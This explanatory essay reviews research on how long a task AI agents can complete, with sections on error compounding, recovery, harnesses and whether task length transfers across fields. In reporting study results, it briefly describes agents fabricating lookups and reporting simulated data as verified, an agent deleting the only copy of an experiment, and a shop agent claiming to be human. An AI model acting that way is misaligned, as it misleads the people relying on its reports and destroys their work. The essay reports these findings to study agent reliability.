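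Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as checking permissions before changing a file. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one. If the separate tasks need H₁, H₂ and so on up to Hₖ actions, the combined task needs

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ + ε

where ε covers the extra work of switching between tasks and checking that one hasn't spoiled another. Three eight-action tasks become one task of at least 24 actions. (METR would reject many such bundles as too easy to split.)

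The study covered more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks in four fields: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Its success curves are for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. As tasks got longer, success rates mostly held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply towards near-total failure. Success rates collapsed very early on web tasks and fell steeply from the start on robot tasks, but held up for longer on operating-system and database tasks.

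If the error rate per step were constant, success would fall fastest at the start. At 90% per step, for example, it goes from 90% to 81% to 73%, with each drop smaller than the last. The plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that errors become more frequent as tasks get longer, or that some of the added steps were harder than the original ones.

The differences between fields are less informative. Wang and colleagues recommend depth extension for operating systems and databases, and breadth extension for websites and robots, so one more extension can add a permission check or two in one field and an entire task in another. Performance on web tasks may have collapsed sooner partly because each extension added more work.

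HORIZON sorts failures into seven types, and one failed run can show several. Wang and colleagues say three occur mostly in long tasks. The agent may ignore an instruction that is still in its context, lose information that no longer fits there, or build on an early mistake until the whole result is wrong. In one example of an ignored instruction, the user says never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on them.

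They report that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. The paper's main text gives the share of each failure type by field, not by task length, so it doesn't show how fast each type grew. Many planning failures also aren't losses of coherence. For example, a robot that starts stacking blocks before clearing a space for them had a bad plan from the beginning. Memory limits, ignored instructions and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of failures, so forgetting alone accounted for at most that share.

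A language model did most of this sorting. Two human experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs agreed with each other at 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model agreed with one of them at 0.84. These labels are good enough to show which failures are common, but a difference of a few percentage points between two types would mean little.

### Failing the same way each time, or differently

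Another way to look for a hard step is to repeat the task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave the same questions to the same model, usually at least 30 times each, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. They call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when the model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures follow no pattern.

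In coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic checks the agent's program passed. Suppose an agent passes one check in 3 of 10 attempts. Its average result is 0.3 and a perfect result is 1, so the squared bias is 0.7² = 0.49. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the total error is 0.70, and the error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.3. An agent that never passes the check, as when a step is beyond its ability, has an error-incoherence of 0. GPT-5 showed this pattern on the METR tasks it always failed.

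However, an agent that passes the check 9 times out of 10 is much better, yet its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.9. The measure describes how much the agent's attempts differ from one another. It does not show whether the agent lost its plan during any of them.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, safety questions and repairs to real software. Errors were less consistent on the questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions lead to longer reasoning, the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially less consistent. The difficulty of the question can't explain this difference, but it is still unclear whether length causes it, because an attempt that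 has already gone wrong will tend to take more actions.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

A toy experiment in the same paper controls step difficulty most tightly. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, using the same kind of calculation at every step. Error-incoherence still rose as the networks took more steps, and making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This is good evidence that length alone can reduce coherence, although results from small networks doing one kind of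 calculation may not apply to agents carrying out varied tasks.

Averaging several attempts at an exam question reduces the variance in proportion to the number averaged, but an agent running a shop can't average 32 different orders once it has sent one.

### Context, notes and the surrounding software

The most obvious source of coherence is the model's context, the text it can take in at once. If agents lost coherence because their context filled up, a larger context would fix the problem.

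Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their context windows filled. They showed each agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), far less than the models could accept. Sonnet stopped selling on day 102 on average, 51 days after its window had filled. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped on day 25, but its window didn't fill until day 111. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the window filled was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a smaller one.

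This is good evidence against the amount of text as the cause, but weaker evidence against lost records. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the context window had filled and old emails were dropping out of it. The agents then depended on their notes, which had no size limit. The human player wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never looked one up, although writing them may have helped it reason.

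The third source is the software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. It calls the model in a loop, carries out its commands, stores and fetches notes, retries failed actions and may pass work to other agents. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, survey 1,547 papers on long tasks and argue that researchers often confuse long context, which is a property of the model, with a long horizon, which is a property of the task, and long-term memory, which is a property of the whole system. A harness that keeps summarising old messages can let a model with a short context complete a long task, though the summaries may leave out something important.

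Chen and colleagues report that the harness, rather than the model, often limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They also list how to divide credit between the model and the harness as an open measurement problem, so no one can yet quantify how often the harness is the limit.

A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more general. If engineers double the horizon by improving the harness, the model knows no more law or medicine than before. A coding harness can save every version of the program, rerun the tests after each edit and show the model what broke, but an agent settling a dead person's estate gets no such help. A harness that only keeps a to-do list and summarises old messages could work almost anywhere, and it would then be fair to call the combination of model and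 harness more general. Researchers could test whether the gains carry over by running one model in several harnesses, then moving the best combination to a different kind of work.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had an AI agent run a real shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs made several changes at once, including adding a second agent as "CEO", so any later improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

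### Long hours with little to remember

A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages but only a few skills. An agent that keeps to its plan all year has shown that it is coherent in this setting. If Andon Labs extended the simulation to ten years, it would be a much harder test of coherence, but it still wouldn't test unrelated skills such as reading X-rays.

A task can also take a person a long time but require very little coherence. Long division by hand to 10,000 decimal places would take about 28 hours at ten seconds a digit, roughly as long as the vending year at the human player's pace. It satisfies METR's rule against tasks that split easily, because each digit depends on the remainder from the one before. But the person needs to remember little besides that remainder, and could forget the rest of the week's work and still continue without a mistake.

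How well a week-long task tests coherence therefore depends on how much of its earlier work the agent must keep in mind. In the long division, the agent needs to remember only one number, while Byrnes's lidar design required him to keep in mind most of what he had worked out so far.

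## Do agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

An agent will make mistakes during a week-long task, and if it keeps its earlier work in mind, it will carry those mistakes forward, so whether it finishes depends partly on whether it notices and repairs them.

### Why recovery matters more on longer tasks

By the c^n formula, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps are fatal and it completes 0.999^100, or 90%. More generally, an agent that errs at a rate e and repairs a share r of its errors completes n steps with probability

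P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

| Steps | Success with no repairs | Success with 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

On short tasks, recovery hardly matters, but at 1,000 steps an agent without it has practically no chance.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round to find the number of steps H that an agent can complete with probability s, when it gets each step right with probability p:

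H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none of them has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Repairing 90% of its errors makes that horizon ten times longer, or 693 steps, and repairing 95% makes it twenty times longer. But an agent that repairs nothing and makes a tenth as many errors also reaches 693 steps, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself show that recovery has improved.

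The recovery calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent can undo any of them, and that repairs take no extra work and cause no new errors. Real agents violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

Agents' errors tend to cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used labels marking each step of an agent's run as right or wrong. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time in computer use (here, tasks done in a terminal). After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. An agent is therefore least reliable right after a mistake, when it should be starting a repair. Some of the increase may come from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to go wrong.

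Some errors are also permanent. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that agents had made while using everyday apps and customer-service tools. They found a working fix for 57, proved from the software's own code that 15 had no fix, and could not settle the other 57. If 12% of errors were permanent, the agent with a 1% error rate would complete at most 89% of 100-step tasks and 30% of 1,000-step tasks, even if it repaired everything else. (The 129 errors are not a random sample, so the 12% is only an illustration.)

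Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that very few of METR's original tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because tasks that did would have made the human timings more expensive to collect. An agent can often start again after deleting the wrong file in a test environment, but it can't take back an email that gave every customer the wrong price.

### How each stage of recovery fails

Recovering from a mistake takes four stages: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, undoing the damage and resuming the task.

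Agents often miss their mistakes because nothing looks wrong at first. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents built on models from 2025. In the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, while the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder with a command that failed without printing anything. It assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

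*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice errors by having them take over computer tasks from failed runs. Each task contained one unrepaired error that the agents weren't told about. Across six agents and six takeover points, no agent noticed the error more than 44.0% of the time or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each task. Kimi-K3, which solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. These errors are probably harder than average to notice, because an agent had already missed or failed to fix each one.

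An agent may know that something is wrong but misidentify the cause. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one agent was setting up a shared folder when it got the message "sudo: not found", which means that a program for running commands as an administrator isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and set up the folder somewhere else. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after recovery became impossible.

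A benchmark can count a run as successful even when the agent has not undone the damage it caused. In the everyday-app tasks that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that the benchmark scored as solved, although the agent had run out of disk space and deleted a directory containing the only copy of a long-running experiment.

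Agents can also correct an error but fail to finish the task. When Dokme and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B repair instructions, it corrected 10 of 18 fixable errors in customer-service tasks but made a complete recovery from none of them. A complete recovery means finishing the job, breaking nothing else and telling the customer about the mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol made a complete recovery 13 times. In another set of tasks, open-weight models later undid 10 of the 57 corrections they had made with repair instructions.

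The same experiment suggests that, in one set of tasks, working out the repair was a bigger obstacle than noticing the error. Dokme and colleagues had 12 models resume from the same errors with four levels of help: none, a notice that an error had occurred, its location, and guidance on repairing it. The best model recovered completely in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with repair guidance, although even a perfect agent would have scored below 100% because some errors had no fix. In the set of tasks with scripted requests, the notice and the location made almost no difference, but repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228.

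### What changed between GPT-4 and o1

The claim that longer horizons come from better recovery goes back to a small count by Kwa and colleagues (2025). They sampled failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, an early reasoning model, and gave each run one label.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
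| Abandoning the task early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 often kept repeating the same failing command, while o1 rarely did. Other models improved in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put some code in the wrong place, made several clumsy attempts to move it, and finally rewrote the whole file.

The increase in early abandonment matters as much. This label covers agents that gave up with a nonsensical answer and those that submitted a solution without checking it. So o1 had mostly learned to respond when a command failed, but it still often submitted work without looking for errors that hadn't triggered a message.

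The samples are tiny, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved the easier ones. The counts also describe how each model failed rather than how often. They support the claim that models became better at handling visible errors, but they can't show how much this improvement contributed to the growth in horizons.

### Whether one error causes the next

Clusters of errors in real runs could mean that mistakes cause further mistakes, or only that some tasks are hard. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by making every step trivial. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, the experiment tested only execution.

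The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Almost all of them got the first turn right, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models still answered almost perfectly at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were affected too. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

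Earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate. When the Qwen3 models were allowed to think before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the models repair their mistakes, because the score counts whether a model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. A model could therefore get full marks on every later turn without ever correcting an earlier mistake.

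When told to recheck their totals, Gemma 3 models improved at first but used up their context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Self-conditioning probably occurs outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues estimated from notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. They admit that deciding which steps were correct is subjective.

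### Correcting one's own errors and other people's

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it never reconsiders what it has written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the model explained that 1 + 1 equals 2 when the user had written 3, but stopped without correcting the same error when it appeared in its own reply.

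Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (share of own errors corrected / share of user's errors corrected)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the errors were identical in both cases. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, with no further training.

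Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary examples of good answers hardly ever show a writer correcting a mistake, whereas text generated by reasoning models is full of phrases such as "wait" and "hold on".

The effect is smaller for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch those errors, but for the rest they may have lacked it or needed a different prompt. The 64.5% figure therefore does not estimate what share of its own mistakes a model could fix if it looked again.

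### Where errors enter and what could catch them

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the tasks were questions that required research. In the runs where they could measure the timing, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through. The most common origin, at 42%, was a wrong decision by an agent with adequate information. Another 26% of the errors were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place.

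In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents sometimes responded to signs of trouble, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

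The sample contains only failures, which makes recovery look worse than it is. If a team had fully repaired its error, the run would probably have succeeded and never entered the study. Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful runs and found that 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of that gap may exist because some errors are easier to fix, but it suggests that recovery is a large part of what separates success from failure on these tasks.

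Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached each error. More than one control could count for the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that have stalled | 40% |
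| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

Restoring a saved state, a standard remedy in computing, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

These percentages are educated guesses, because an AI model, Claude, did all the labelling, no human checked its consistency, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls added. Some of the failures were also not the agents' own. One system contributed 58 runs to the larger of the study's two collections. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in nearly all of those 26 the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

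Most of the controls in the table would be part of the harness, so a gain from adding them wouldn't mean the model itself notices more of its mistakes.

### Recovery depends on feedback

Software tasks give agents unusually good feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved 72% of the tasks. They credit the tests and error messages, which confirmed repairs and exposed mistakes the agents had missed.

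In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this low success rate to poorer feedback. In scientific data analysis, agents tended to miss their mistakes and to leave them unfixed. When they noticed a mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

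The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in which models attempted them, and terminals print plenty of error messages too. Still, Kwa and colleagues had reported a similar weakness within METR's suite. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required guessing a hidden mathematical function when each attempt to gather information carried a penalty. Without an easy way to check an answer, the agents often couldn't tell whether they were right.

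In much professional work, nothing signals a mistake soon after it is made. If a researcher compares patients who chose a treatment with patients who refused it, the software will analyse the data without reporting an error, even though the two groups may have differed from the start. A company that sets its prices too low may see sales rise and take this for success. Even in Vending-Bench, an agent that pays 40% too much for its stock gets no error message.

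An agent can therefore have a long time horizon on software tasks because it responds well to feedback that other jobs don't provide. This ability is useful, and it may be all the agent needs in a job with equally good feedback. But it is weak evidence that the agent would notice a flaw in its own research design.

### Whether the habit of checking transfers

There is some evidence that models can learn a general habit of checking. Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The test problems were mathematical, but more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model can't have learned the relevant mathematics from them. It must have learned something closer to a habit of reconsidering.

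Hu and colleagues got a similar result with agents. They trained a model on about 8,600 recoveries from real errors, and the share of errors it noticed on new tasks rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Its success rate from a clean start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5% on one benchmark and from 24.1% to 34.9% on another. The researchers had built their training tasks from the first benchmark, so the second gain is better evidence of transfer. But the training examples also showed the agent how to finish computer tasks, so some of the improvement may not come from better recovery.

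The ability to find someone else's errors may also transfer to new domains. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in coding and terminal runs, and it could also find them in biological data analysis, which was not in its training. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts raised the success rate on those tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%. The gain is modest, and analysing biological data is much closer to programming than negotiating a contract is.

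The opposing argument is that checkers find only the mistakes they can recognise. Zhao and colleagues asked an AI monitor to read unfinished coding runs and say whether each had already failed beyond recovery. The monitor caught 18.2% of such failures when it had only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the requirements. For failures caused by ignoring a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. In software, the user often states the requirements or writes them into tests, but in research or business, working them out is often part of the job and takes knowledge of the field.

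Zhao and colleagues found that 57.9% of the decisive errors in coding came from ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information. More careful checking could have prevented many of these. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, which checking alone wouldn't fix. That share would presumably be larger in a field the model knows less well.

The habit of checking for mistakes most likely carries over from software to other work better than the ability to recognise them. Researchers could test this directly by planting comparable errors in several kinds of work, with and without automatic feedback, and checking whether the agents with the longest time horizons on software tasks also find the most errors in other work.

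## Does task length mean the same in different kinds of work?

Planting errors in several kinds of work would test only one ability, so a broader check is to calculate a separate time horizon for each kind. If task length tracked generality closely, a model's horizons would be similar across fields. A model that could do two-hour software tasks could also do roughly two-hour tasks in mathematics, driving or law. Longer tasks would also have to be harder for AI in every field, because a horizon can't be calculated where they aren't.

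### METR's horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes this check with nine existing benchmarks. The study covers science questions, contest mathematics, programming, computer use, video and self-driving cars. METR took most of the AI scores from public leaderboards and fitted its usual logistic curve to them, with an allowance for lucky guesses:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

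Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/4 for a question with four options. As before, h is the horizon, t is the task length, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Estimating both h and b requires separate results for shorter and longer tasks, but many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage. In those cases METR assumed that b was 0.6, roughly its average on METR's own suite, and solved for h. The assumed b can change h a great deal. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person ten minutes, guessing never works, and a model passes 90% of the tasks. The model's horizon is about two hours if b is 0.6, 36 minutes if b is 1.2, and 74 hours if b is 0.25. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a b below 0.25.

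Some of the human times are also rough. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, timed himself on sample problems from one mathematics benchmark. For a set of programming puzzles, he estimated the times from how long similar puzzles had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

In spring 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, so METR's software figures were not unusual. On visual computer use, which means operating websites and ordinary programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about 1 to 2.5 minutes for a model with a software horizon of 100 minutes.

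Part of the reason may have been that agents struggled to use a mouse accurately. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined, although the agents had often planned the steps correctly. An agent can therefore plan well enough for a long task and still fail a two-minute one because it clicks in the wrong place. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking explains the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents could read a web page's underlying code.

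The pattern is similar in physical work. In a January 2026 note, one of the main contributors to METR's original paper puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

The study provides little evidence about most jobs. METR acknowledges that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Chen and colleagues point out that few benchmarks report how long people take, so researchers often can't calculate a comparable horizon even where AI scores exist.

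### A gap between neighbouring fields

Horizons can also differ between kinds of work that look alike. Offensive cybersecurity, or breaking into computer systems, is close to the work in METR's suite, which includes some security tasks. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, put the horizon of the best models of June 2025 at only six minutes on such work, doubling about every five months. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of two hours on software tasks.

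Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later repeated the exercise with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached time horizons of about three hours. That is a quarter of Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks and below the lower end of METR's confidence interval for it.

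The gap seems to have shrunk from twentyfold to fourfold in less than a year, but most of that is probably due to the change in method. Peters tested the models in a single shot, while Lyptus gave them a budget of two million tokens. At Peters's growth rate, a six-minute horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes by the time Opus 4.6 came out.

### When longer tasks are hardly harder

Nguyen and Fithian state formally that a horizon requires the success rate to fall continuously as tasks take humans longer, because otherwise the curve has no unique point where it crosses 50%. If the curve falls only slightly, it still crosses 50%, but a small change in the scores moves the crossing a long way.

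Questions about long videos barely meet the requirement that success fall as tasks get longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculates that, on this trend, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. Doubling the length of those parts lowered success by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect.

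METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps, which would make n in the c^n formula about the same for a two-minute video as for a forty-minute one. A video's running time is also a poor substitute for task length, because a person can skip ahead. So this exception shows that some quantities resembling human working time fail as measures, not that working time itself does.

The result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is harder to explain. The jobs have real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need, but o1's success rate had no significant relation to price. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble those in other software benchmarks, and its January 2026 note still offers no explanation. Prices may depend on things other than hours, but the result shows that even within software, the link between human effort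 and difficulty for AI needs testing.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the question, covers far more occupations. The team wrote about 12,000 examples of tasks from a US government catalogue of jobs and collected answers from 41 language models. Experienced workers estimated how long each task takes a person and judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the acceptance rate by 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to about 53%. The slope the paper reports for METR's data implies a drop of about 26 points for the same increase.

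When a curve was fitted to each of 22 job families, longer tasks were significantly harder for the models in half of the families, and length had no clear effect in the rest.

| Job family | Average task length | Answers accepted without edits | Effect of a tenfold longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 55.6% | About 7 points lower |
| Management | 16.8 hours | 56.0% | About 7 points lower |
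| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 64.9% | No clear effect |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% | No clear effect |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 5.1 hours | 69.0% | No clear effect |

The models failed more often at legal tasks than at computing tasks, even though the legal tasks were half as long on average. Legal work was therefore hard for these models mainly for reasons other than its length.

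Curves this flat produce absurd horizons. The curve for all the tasks together crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at about three seconds. Doubling times become misleading too, because raising a nearly level curve slightly moves the point where it crosses a given success rate to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task that frontier models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend, but in the same data the failure rate took more than two years to halve. They therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

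The true curves may be steeper than they look. Mertens and colleagues put the necessary information into the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. A job that takes a person a week may lose much of its difficulty when someone condenses it into a single question. The workers' time estimates also contain errors, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope. The study is good evidence that task length predicts little about self-contained written work, but weaker evidence about agents that spend days acting on a real system.

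### Short games that defeated long-horizon models

Task length is not a good guide across fields, because a model with a horizon of many hours in one field can struggle with ten-minute tasks in another. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small computer games, was a clear example when it appeared in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the games, provides no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning.

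The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score based on how few moves a player needs. It uses this efficiency as a proxy for intelligence, which its framework defines as efficient learning. To score 100%, an AI must complete every level of every game about as efficiently as the median person who completed it. A low score can therefore mean that an agent fails most levels, or that it finishes them in far more moves than people need.

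In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public tried games they had never seen. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people beat each one. On the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Participants tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, so each attempt lasted roughly ten minutes, and probably longer for those who finished the game.

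Frontier AI scored 0.26% at the launch. That month, Cotra reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks, about seventy times the length of one of these games.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, the best verified score on games that are not fully public was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for Astra on the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

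The early failures look more like the result of a hard step than of lost coherence. ARC Prize found a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it could solve. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the obstacle is perceiving a grid of numbers as objects that move and interact. Its agent cleared 143 of 183 public levels, and on those it typically used about three-quarters as many actions as people did.

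Some of the missing ability was already in the models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which the model writes down a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what actually happens, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without the harness and 95.35% with it. (Zeng and colleagues reran the games with weak results at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which accounts for some of the gain.)

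Memory also mattered. GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize let it keep its hidden reasoning between requests. So a game that takes a person ten minutes can depend heavily on how well an agent remembers what it has learned, even though it would count as an easy task if difficulty were measured by human time.

These dates also bear on Ngo's prediction that AI would master tasks of equal length at about the same time. By April 2025, o3 could complete about half of two-hour software tasks, but fifteen months later the best model on the standard setup still scored under 8% on ten-minute games. That delay is long for AI progress, though shorter than the multi-year delay that would make task length nearly useless as a measure.

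The gap has since mostly closed, and over the same months software horizons grew from about 12 hours to about a week. The models may have become better at learning in general, which would have improved both results, or developers may have worked on each kind of task separately. We can't tell which from the scores. ARC-AGI-3 was a prominent target, with more than $2 million in prizes for its 2026 competition and public games that anyone could practise on.

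ARC-AGI-3 also exaggerates the usual gap, because its designers wanted games that people could solve and AI could not. ARC Prize describes Astra's result as progress towards generalisation but doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

### The missing ten-minute AGI

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why billions of people were still writing their own emails in spring 2025, when most emails take less than an hour to write and the best models had horizons of about an hour. If AI could do most one-hour tasks, it should have taken over most ten-minute ones long before.

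Ho gives three reasons why it hadn't. First, horizons vary by field, and by one measure only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, with software tasks making up an even smaller share. Second, many jobs need success rates of 95% or more, and horizons at those rates are much shorter. Third, real tasks are tied to other tasks and depend on knowledge that a model doesn't have.

Ho's inbox illustrates the last reason. To answer a message about a possible job, a model would need to know whether he wanted the job and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what he and a colleague had said in conversation. Current models could write either email fluently if they had this information.

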